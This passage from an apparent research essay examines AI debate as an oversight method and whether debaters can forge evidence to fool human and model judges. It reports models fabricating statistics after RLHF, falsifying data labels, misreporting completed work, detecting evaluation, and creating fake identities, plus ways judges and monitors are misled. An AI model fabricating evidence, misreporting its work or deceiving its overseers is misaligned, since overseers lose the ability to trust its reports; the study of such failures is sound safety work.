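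Kenton and colleagues took this comparison as a sign that the judge's accuracy came more from checked quotations than from the arguments. That may be right, but the argument-only debates had neither quotations nor verification, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Testing that would have required a version in which debaters could quote or invent freely and the judge saw no labels. If accuracy then fell to the level of the argument-only debates, most of the benefit would have come from verification. It could fall even lower, since an invented quotation may persuade a judge more than a bare assertion.

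Kenton and colleagues repeated the hidden-text design on two datasets besides QuALITY, using 128 questions from each and Gemini Pro 1.5 as debaters. One, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The other, GPQA, is a set of very hard science questions, which they adapted by giving the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer and letting them quote from it. The debater assigned the wrong answer therefore had to build its case from a text explaining why the other answer was correct.

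On these tasks, judges did best when they read the text themselves, even the weakest judge, a small model called Gemma 7B. Debate gave Gemma 7B no advantage over answering without the text. For the other three judges, debate recovered part of what they lost by not seeing it. A judge that can read the source should therefore do so rather than rely on the debaters' selections.

The tasks without a hidden text had no checker, since there was nothing to check against. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates from two of these tasks in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Most of the errors came from faulty logic, ambiguous questions or weak debating, but in one debate the judge could not have settled the dispute without verified outside information. That share is small, but the questions were about logic and common misconceptions, which seldom depend on a document or a measurement.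 A debate about whether a test took place would depend almost entirely on such evidence.

### What a matching quotation can hide

A debater can mislead a judge with words that pass the string match.

Debaters can still mislead with verified quotations by taking them out of context. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody who knew Reyes believed that she had sold the ship." A debater could quote "she had sold the ship", and the checker would mark it as verified. The checker also ignores punctuation, so a debater could turn a character's suspicious question, "You sold the ship?", into the statement "You sold the ship." Even a full and accurate quotation can mislead if the character speaking is lying or mistaken. Kenton and colleagues also found that when they asked for "quotes", their debaters often looked only for lines of dialogue, so they changed the word to "passages".

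An opponent who has read the story can answer all of this by quoting the rest of the sentence. Selective quotation is harder to counter because the judge does not know what is missing. Khan and colleagues recorded the causes of every wrong verdict by a human judge in their main test, 161 out of 953, allowing more than one cause per verdict. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided those that would have proved them wrong. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it did not exist.

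Debate is supposed to solve this by giving the opposing debater a reason to find the missing passage. It did help: judges were wrong after 12% of debates, compared with 22% of consultancies. But in 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for example because the story only implied it.

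The remedy also requires both debaters to have the same text. They did in every hidden-text experiment, but they may not have the same evidence in a safety test. If a debater shows only the passing run, the opponent needs access to the test server to show the failures. Without it, the opponent knows little more about them than the judge does.

Finally, a source may be wrong. Experiments that used fiction avoided this problem, because whatever the narrator reports is true in the story. But finding a quoted sentence in a scientific paper does not show that the experiment behind it was sound.

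### Debaters who verify their own evidence

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment that used real sources and deliberately included some unreliable ones. The researchers selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds before a human judge, who could question them between rounds but could not see the sources. Half of the judges originally recruited held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptical of those views.

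The researchers gave the debaters a pool of web sources for each claim. Reliable sources were easy to find, but the researchers often had to search disreputable sites to support the false versions of claims. They then had GPT-4o expand the short snippets from the search results to give the debaters enough material to cite. The researchers say they took care to keep these expansions faithful to the originals. But the debaters were working partly from text that another model had written, so a quote could match that text exactly without appearing on the web page.

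Neither the description of the protocol nor the instructions to the models mention such a match. The debaters put their evidence inside tags modelled on those in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where software added the "verified" mark after checking. Here the debaters wrote the mark themselves and added a web address. Some instructions asked for a "key insight" of five to ten words inside the tags, which did not have to be a quotation. The corresponding instructions for model judges said that evidence counted as verified if it came with an address. Nobody outside the debate was assigned to open the address or compare the page with the debater's account of it.

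The debaters also had a reason to stretch the truth, because their instructions included the reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

Debate still raised judges' accuracy by about seven percentage points from start to finish, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The ten-point gap between the two final scores probably overstates the benefit of debate. The researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges were more careful and more practised. The rise within debates is less open to this objection because it compares the same people before and after.

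The improvement suggests that an opponent can help somewhat even when nobody checks the evidence. It does not show how well judges cope with forgery. The debaters had real sources for both sides, so they had less need to invent evidence. The reported results cover judges' accuracy and confidence and the debaters' persuasive strategies, but not how many citations were accurate.

In one published consultancy, the consultant had to deny a true claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. It cited a study of an outbreak in a Guangzhou restaurant. The study supported the claim, but the consultant told the judge that the direction of the airflow was responsible, not the air conditioning. The judge went from 75% confidence that the claim was true to complete confidence that it was false. The judge could not read the study, so the consultant did not need to forge a source.

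In the other, the consultant argued that men had been as willing as women to take precautions against the virus, and described two surveys, one with more than 2,000 participants and one with more than 3,000. The judge asked whether the surveys had accounted for cultural and regional differences. The consultant said they had and explained how. Those details may be accurate or invented, and the judge had no way to check. Questioning can expose a weak step in an argument, but it may just produce more unverified detail when only the debater has seen the evidence.

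### Requiring evidence that the judge can check

Khan and colleagues acknowledge how much their results depend on the checker. Without it, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge could not discover this. They restrict their conclusions to debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Based on the experiment, they propose grounding debates in evidence that someone can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources or data. Debaters might use simulators in mathematics, for example, and experimental data in physics.

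Kenton and colleagues doubt that a tool like the quotation checker will be realistic once debaters are far more capable than their judges. The checker needs a fixed text that everyone accepts as the source. The proposal for physics shows the difficulty, because a debate can rely on experimental data only if the judge has some reason to believe that the experiment produced them. If a debater supplies the data, they need checking too, which would require something like a record of where they came from or a repeat of the experiment.

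A strict rule would also hurt honest debaters. Khan and colleagues note that a stronger model may know things that it cannot easily cite and that no particular tool can confirm. If the judge ignored every factual claim without checkable support, a debater who was right because of such knowledge would lose to one who was wrong but had a quotation. In their error analysis, they found a mild version of this problem in debates where it was hard to demonstrate the right answer by quoting the story.

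Later work has also tried approaches other than software checkers. Liu and colleagues told debaters not to invent facts, which is a weaker safeguard than software because it depends on the debaters obeying. Mahmud and colleagues let a model invent facts, but no opponent argued the other side. The debates in these studies prevented, labelled or forbade forged evidence, or left it uncounted. None of the studies measured how often a judge picks the right answer when one debater can forge evidence, the other can only dispute it, and the judge has no label showing whom to believe.

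## Do AI systems fabricate evidence, and can judges tell?

AI systems do fabricate evidence, even in ordinary work when nobody has asked them to win an argument. The rate varies widely. In one test, two OpenAI models released two months apart falsified research data at rates that differed by a factor of about 200. People are poor at spotting fabrications by inspection, and unsupported claims about where a piece of evidence came from often sway model judges. But the studies behind both findings included no opponent who could challenge the evidence.

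### Learning to convince

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to be right or only to seem right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a dataset also used in several of the debate experiments. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

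The question-answering model was trained with two different rewards. One was designed to match human ratings of arguments that Khan and colleagues had collected. The other was designed to match the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

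People then judged work the models produced before and after this training. Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
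| Questions, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They had not become careless, since the evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting model misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

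Some of the persuasion came from invented evidence. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with a vague argument in its own words. After training, it used passages formatted as quotations, full of dollar figures and researchers' names. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

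The model also fabricated evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Training made the fabrications more convincing. The model had first learned to argue by imitating the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, in which a platform verified every quotation. It could produce arguments that looked like those, but nothing verified its own quotations.

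Wen and colleagues did not count how many arguments contained fabrications. The trained model also contradicted itself less and used subtler fallacies, so we don't know what share of the evaluators' extra errors came from false evidence. Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had only three minutes for a long passage. But a debate judge who cannot see the source may be worse off, since these evaluators could at least look for the quoted words.

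The programming results show that a genuine test log can mislead anyone who takes it as proof that a program works. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's own, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Authenticating the log of the evaluator's tests would not catch this problem, because the log would be genuine.

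Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained by RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that works well on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that ordinary training produces.

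### Mistakes and fabrications

A model fabricates evidence when it reports a test it never ran, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Developers more often measure ordinary factual errors, such as giving the wrong date for a battle. In 2025, for example, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the factual claims GPT-5 made while thinking at length with web access were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its earlier model o3. Those figures are a poor guide to how often either model would invent a log.

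A judge can reject a made-up log without knowing why the debater made it up, but the reason affects what to expect from other exhibits. Honest mistakes should hurt a debater's case about as often as they help it, and should become rarer as models improve. Fabrications that training rewards nearly always help the side that offers them. They are systematic errors, which running more debates does not average out, and better models may produce more convincing ones.

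It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it could not take, such as running code on a laptop of its own, and defended those claims when users questioned them. Training that rewards correct-looking answers could encourage this. But the model could also have been imitating human programmers in its training data, who might truthfully say the same thing. Transluce also suggested that, because the model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, it may have made up a plausible history when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

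The last explanation matters for debate because judges are supposed to question debaters about their evidence. A debater with no record of how it obtained a log might make up a detailed answer even if the log is genuine.

### How often recent models fabricate

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its abilities and safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a case very close to a forged test log. While updating an internal research draft, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, wrote that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script assigned the known answer, and that the calculation it described had never produced that number. Anyone who looked only at the script's output would have seen the right result.

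OpenAI also observed the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. It suspects the model's greater persistence is partly responsible, and found this behavior more pronounced when instructions stressed persistence. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, however, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than its predecessor. A model can therefore be less honest than its predecessor when it works alone on a long task, even if it is more honest in conversation.

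The card does not give a separate rate for fabricated results, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* highlights a broader figure. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. According to Transformer, this category includes making up research results, but it also includes uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, put the rate at about one in 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol on another set of tasks and about one in 1,600 for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

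Milder misbehaviour is far more common. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 19% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 14% of GPT-6 Astra's at the two lower levels of severity. The company says such problems are often overstated confidence or success. A false report that a test succeeded is a serious problem for a debate judge, even if it only slightly annoys a programmer.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, came closest to measuring forgery. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo then ran GPT-6 Astra another 20,000 times with prompts explaining how inaccurate data would harm welfare. At the earlier rate, about 34 of these runs would have had false labels, but none did. This suggests that the model could have labelled the data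 correctly in the earlier runs. In response to some follow-up questions, it repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction, so a judge could not rely on cross-examination to bring out the truth.

Anthropic's models show similar differences. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models that lacked a tool often wrote out a fake command and result, while Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it did not have the tool. On the related test, it avoided such inventions 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model.

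| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Invented capabilities or tool results (Anthropic) | Best earlier model: 38.2% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |
| Serious misbehaviour of any kind in coding tasks (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.13% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.06% |

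The rows measure different things in different settings, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Every row shows an improvement. OpenAI also found improvement in two tests designed to provoke dishonesty. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and was ten times as likely to fail to mention that its search tool was not working.

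Training can evidently reduce fabrication, but there are two reasons to doubt that debaters would behave as well. First, models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Second, OpenAI penalises cheating during training, whereas debate training rewards a model for winning. The forgery rate *f* in the log example could be much higher after debate training than in any of these tests.

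In tests of GPT-6 Astra reported in the same system card, UK AISI found no case of the model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. It did find that in simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model sometimes attacked software projects outside the scope of its task, and its methods included creating fake identities to deceive the developers. A debater with the same skill could fabricate both a log and the laboratory that vouches for it.

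It may also become harder to tell fabrication from error. OpenAI knew that GPT-5.6 Sol's claim about the equation was deliberate because its monitors could read the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, and OpenAI warns that without such evidence, an honest mistake can look the same as strategic misbehaviour.

### Whether people can recognise fakes

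The low threshold in Rule 901(a) leaves the jury to decide whether an exhibit is genuine, which makes sense only if jurors can tell. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall.

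Participants' accuracy was at chance for images and audio, where they were too ready to accept synthetic items as genuine. It was below chance for video and text, where they were too ready to dismiss genuine items as fakes. In debate, accepting fakes rewards the forger, and dismissing genuine exhibits punishes an honest debater. Most exhibits in existing debates are text, a medium in which these participants tended to reject genuine items.

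Below-chance accuracy is worse than having no ability to spot fakes, because the judge then believes fakes more often than genuine evidence. Suppose 60% of the logs a judge sees are genuine, and the judge believes 45% of the genuine ones and 55% of the fakes. A log the judge believes then has only a 55% chance of being genuine. The judge would do better to ignore how authentic the log looks and assume a 60% chance.

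Participants with legal training did no better than those without it. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst. Doing the task made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. A debate judge therefore could not rely on checking only the exhibits that seem doubtful. Wang and colleagues conclude that courts should sometimes require more proof of authenticity than they do now.

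The study had enough participants to measure average accuracy on these 28 items precisely, but 28 is a small sample of the exhibits a court might see. People who can't tell real from fake should score around 50%, so a lower score suggests that some items misled most people in the same direction, perhaps because a genuine passage was clumsy or a fake was unusually polished. A different set of items could have produced a score slightly above chance. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 papers on detecting deepfakes found average accuracy of about 56%, which was not reliably better than guessing. On either estimate, a judge learns almost nothing about whether an exhibit is real by looking at it.

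In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants whether a machine had written each news article they judged and, separately, whether its content was legitimate or fake. People had written some of the articles, and six language models had written the others. Participants could not reliably tell machine writing from human writing, whichever model had produced it.

Separating the questions matters because a machine can write something true. A genuine test log is machine-generated, and so is nearly everything else an AI debater would offer, including its honest summaries. A judge in a debate needs to know whether the test happened, which even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish. Wang and colleagues' task suits photographs and recordings better, because an AI-generated photograph of an accident cannot be what its proponent says it is. A forged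 log also offers fewer clues than a fake photograph or recording, which may contain strange hands or an unnatural voice. The log contains only lines of text that a real test could have produced.

### Whether model judges do better

Researchers have tested model judges mostly by changing the stated source of an answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gave models pairs of answers with arbitrary source labels, such as "expert", "human" or "LLM", then swapped the labels and measured how much the verdicts changed. A judge that considered only the answers would have given the same verdicts after the swap.

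The labels influenced the judges' verdicts. Judges preferred answers labelled as human to the same answers labelled as a model's, and preferred either to answers of unknown origin. The "expert" label had an even stronger effect, particularly on GPT-4o. On one dataset, swapping labels that dated the answers to 2025 and 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. The judges never mentioned the labels in their written explanations.

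*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to six kinds of cue, including the supposed author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Judges rarely acknowledged a cue, even when it changed their verdicts sharply. Closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o were as biased as open-weight ones and less likely to acknowledge the cues. In a debate, this would make a false claim about an exhibit's origin hard to counter, because the judge's reasons might not show the opponent that the claim had decided the verdict.

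Chen and colleagues attached fake references to answers in a 2024 comparison of human and model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that the comparison exposed weakness to such authority cues, to misinformation and to attractive formatting, among other faults. Warning judges does not reliably help. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites work by Hwang and colleagues in which appeals to authority still raised a model judge's scores even when it was instructed to resist them. Khan and colleagues had more success when they told judges to take account of the "unverified" marks, perhaps because the marks showed exactly which quotations to discount.

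In these experiments, the judge saw only a transcript and could not check what it was told. *Grounded but Not Immune*, published in November 2026, let judges use tools to inspect the work directly. In its leading example, an AI agent had to move 200 rows of data from one database to another. Two judges each confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false assessment from an earlier screening, presented as an expert's. That judge failed the agent and scored the work 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99.

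We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but it is worrying for any scheme that uses a screener, because the judge deferred to the screener despite having better evidence. If a screener had wrongly called a genuine log a forgery, a judge like this might have rejected the log even after confirming the test result itself. The two judges that Elasky and colleagues found treating a critic's disagreement as testimony made a similar mistake.

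These experiments measure how much unsupported claims about the origin of evidence sway a judge whose task is something else. None of them shows whether a model can recognise a forgery when asked to look for one. A debate judge's position is closer to the first situation, but a separate screener with no verdict to reach might do better.

### What an opponent changes

In all of these tests, the judge assesses the item without help. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study saw a clip or a passage and classified it. A juror would also hear where it came from, who had kept it and what the other side thought was wrong with it. Courts have always admitted evidence that is easy to falsify, such as a witness's own account, and have relied more on questioning and context than on how true the evidence seems. Poor results on isolated items therefore do not prove that juries or debate judges will be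 fooled as often.

An opponent helps most when it can point to something the judge can check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to search it. An opponent who knew the passage could have told them that the dollar figures appeared nowhere in it, and they could have confirmed this quickly. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates did much better on the same dataset without seeing the passages. But they also had different questions, more time and software that checked quotations, so the opponent may not explain the whole gap.

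The benefit shrinks when the opponent can only say that an exhibit looks fake, because a debater can say that about a genuine exhibit too. Suppose again that 60% of logs are genuine. If the opponent objects to every fake and to half of the genuine logs, a log it objects to has a 43% chance of being genuine, and a log it doesn't object to is certainly genuine. But if there is no penalty for objecting, an opponent trained to win will object to every log that hurts its case, and its objections will leave the chance at 60%.

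False objections may work better than true ones. People in Wang and colleagues' study already tended to dismiss genuine text, and a debater who calls a genuine log a forgery would be encouraging the same mistake. Lawyers use the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a party gains by calling real evidence fake once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. The "expert" in *Grounded but Not Immune* similarly condemned good work, and the judge accepted the criticism.

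A fair test would let one debater forge exhibits and let the other call any exhibit fake. It would record how often the judge accepted forgeries and how often it rejected genuine exhibits. Comparing debates with and without the opponent would then show whether objections help the judge tell forged exhibits from genuine ones or only make it more suspicious of all exhibits. Even when an objection succeeds, the judge has usually already read the forgery, which may still affect the verdict.

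## Can a judge disregard evidence later shown to be fake?

Provisional trust is safe only if the judge can withdraw it. If a judge has spent half a debate treating a test log as genuine and a screener then reports that the debater faked it, the judge must be able to stop relying on it. People can do this only partly, and so can model judges when the log stays in the transcript. But a model judge, unlike a person, can start again from a transcript that never contained the log.

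Learning that evidence is fake can justify a different belief from the one the judge held before seeing it. In the earlier example, where half of the debaters without a genuine log forge one, a judge who trusts the log is 94% confident that the component is safe. On learning that the log is fake, the judge should drop to about 17%, well below the initial 50%. The judge can go wrong by still believing some of the log's contents, or by rejecting conclusions that other evidence supports.

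### Instructions to jurors

When jurors hear something they should not have, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. Psychologists use mock trials to test whether this works. One group reads a case without the disputed evidence, and another reads it with the evidence and an instruction to ignore it. If the instruction worked, the two groups would reach the same verdicts.

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and instructions to disregard it did not reliably remove the effect. The remaining effect was small but robust, according to passages quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*. For evidence that favoured the prosecution, more of the effect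 remained when the trial judge gave no reason for excluding it or indicated that it was obtained illegally. Instructions may even backfire by drawing attention to the evidence, according to a 2000 review quoted by Stetson University (2025).

The reason for exclusion matters because an illegally recorded confession may be true, and a juror who ignores it risks acquitting a guilty person. A juror has no such reason to keep relying on a forged log. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, cites a 1997 experiment in which jurors followed the instruction to disregard evidence when it lacked credibility, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality. If that holds generally, the average from the mock trials overstates how hard it would be for people to disregard a proven fake.

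Some fakes may still be harder to disregard than others. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors ignored ordinary inadmissible evidence, but unusual inadmissible evidence pushed them toward conviction. A judge may therefore find it easier to disregard a fake page of test results than a startling fake recording.

### Trial judges who have already seen the evidence

When there is no jury, US courts generally presume that the trial judge can ignore evidence that he or she has read and excluded. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this on sitting trial judges at five judicial conferences. The judges decided short written cases. Some received a version with inadmissible information, and the rest received the same case without it. Where judges had to rule on whether they could use the information, the table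 includes only those who ruled that they could not.

| Inadmissible information | Decision | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's private admission to a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
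| A plaintiff's old convictions for swindling | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession taken after the defendant asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The trial judges seem to have disregarded the search results and the confession, since neither difference was statistically significant. But a small influence could have gone undetected. In the search case, the sample had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points. The result for the swindling convictions was borderline. The confession figures come from a blog post about the study, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011).

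Most of this information was relevant and, within the story, true. In the third case, the plaintiff claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit, but on tape he told his lawyer that he had never asked for one. A trial judge who let the tape affect the verdict had good reason to think the claim was false, and the judge's only mistake was to break the rule against using the tape. A judge who learns that a log is forged has no such reason to keep believing it. The settlement demands are more like forged evidence, because a party can choose any number. A demand for $10 million nearly tripled the average award, even though the materials included a reminder to the trial judges that settlement talks were inadmissible.

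Trial judges who ruled the tape inadmissible still seemed to be influenced by it. Of those who excluded it, 29.2% found for the plaintiff, compared with 25% of those who admitted it. Only twelve admitted it, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the two groups, but both figures are far below the 55.6% among trial judges who never heard the tape. A debate judge that screens its own exhibits is in the same position as these trial judges. Some of the trial judges anticipated the problem, including one who added a "recuse self" box to the questionnaire and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that trial judges should perhaps step aside even when they don't sense any influence.

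### What a retraction leaves behind

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people learn that something they read was false, which is closer to the case of a forged exhibit. In the standard experiment, described in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says that the liquids did not cause the fire. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The correction usually makes them rely less on the liquids in their answers, but they often still do so more than people who never read about the liquids. Psychologists call this remaining reliance the *continued influence effect*.

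*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that the effect can occur even in people who remember the correction, and in people warned beforehand that misinformation tends to persist. That is discouraging for provisional trust, which depends on the judge knowing from the start that the exhibit may turn out to be fake. More active preparation may help, since *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that inoculation, which prepares people to resist misleading claims before they meet them, reduces the effect.

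A 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation without fully erasing it. How well a correction works depends on the coherence of the message, its fit with the audience's views, repetition, timing and the credibility of the source. A debater can partly control repetition and timing, for example by introducing a forged log in its first speech and citing it in every later one, so that the judge relies on it for as long as possible before the screener reports.

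*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* sets out two rival explanations of the effect. One is that people retrieve the false claim from memory but not the correction. The other is that a retraction leaves a gap in people's mental model of an event, and they go on using the discredited information because nothing else fills it. The second explanation suggests that filling the gap would help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) concludes from earlier research that people need a coherent alternative explanation, not just a correction.

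Suppose the component has run for a month without failing, and the judge has attributed this to its sound design, which the log seemed to confirm. When the log turns out to be forged, the judge still needs an explanation for the month without failures, and may drift back to thinking that the design is sound. An opponent who also shows that the component was hardly used that month gives the judge another explanation. A judge may find it easier to disregard a fake that explains nothing else. In studies of how people form impressions of one another, retracted accusations sometimes have no lasting effect, and *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that this may be because the accusations do not fit with the other information given.

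A full rebuttal can correct beliefs much better than a bare retraction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a language model argue to each participant for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model could lie and invent evidence, and belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it started.

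This shows that people can reverse a belief built on false evidence, but not that the evidence lost all its influence. Other participants talked only to a model that argued against their conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by 12.1 points. The people who had first heard the false case ended up about six points less sceptical than this group. The two groups had different conversations, so the gap only weakly suggests that the false case still influenced people after the rebuttal. The rebuttal also needed a model that had information about which claims were false and what was true instead, and a debater may lack both kinds of information about its opponent's log.

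### Whether people believe first and doubt later

A deeper worry is that nobody can consider an exhibit without first believing it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept a statement as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards, with effort. Gilbert took the idea from Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. If Gilbert is right, even a judge that means to trust the log only provisionally will fully believe it for a moment, and a distraction then can make the belief persist.

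Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 by teaching people supposed translations of words from an unfamiliar language. A signal after each translation marked it as true or false, and on some trials a tone then interrupted the participants. Interruptions made them more likely to remember false translations as true, but not true ones as false. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, participants read crime reports in which text colour marked some statements as false, and some participants had to watch for certain digits as they read. These distracted readers recommended much longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse than when they made it sound milder. The difference was small among readers who could concentrate.

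Hasson, Simmons and Todorov objected in 2005 that people learned almost nothing from being told that Gilbert's statements were false. Someone who learns that a strange word does not mean "star" still has little idea what it means. When Hasson and colleagues used statements that were informative if false, such as that a person owns a television, interruption no longer made people believe them. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found in 2009 that people can reject false statements quickly, even under distraction, when they have relevant knowledge. Street and Richardson later found that people were less biased toward belief when they could answer that they were unsure.

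These objections support provisional trust, because a forged log is informative. It suggests that the debater had no genuine one, and it casts doubt on the debater's other evidence. A judge who remembers that a log may be real or fake, and who can record it as "not yet checked", has a better chance of suspending belief than Gilbert's participants had. But the objections show only that people can suspend belief under favourable conditions. A tired judge reading a long technical debate may be more like the distracted readers of the crime reports.

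### Telling a model judge to disregard an exhibit

Models have some advantages over people as judges. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, given a case based on a war crimes appeal, disregarded how sympathetic the defendant was, which had influenced human judges. But ignoring a legally irrelevant fact is different from giving up a factual claim that turns out to be false.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested the second ability in seven open-weight models on two sets of factual multiple-choice questions. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over several turns and then withdrew it. Shnaidman compared the model's answers with those it gave when the user had never applied pressure. Telling the model to ignore the earlier claim and having the user admit to being wrong each restored the original behaviour in only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set.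 Asking the model to verify its answer restored it in 3.

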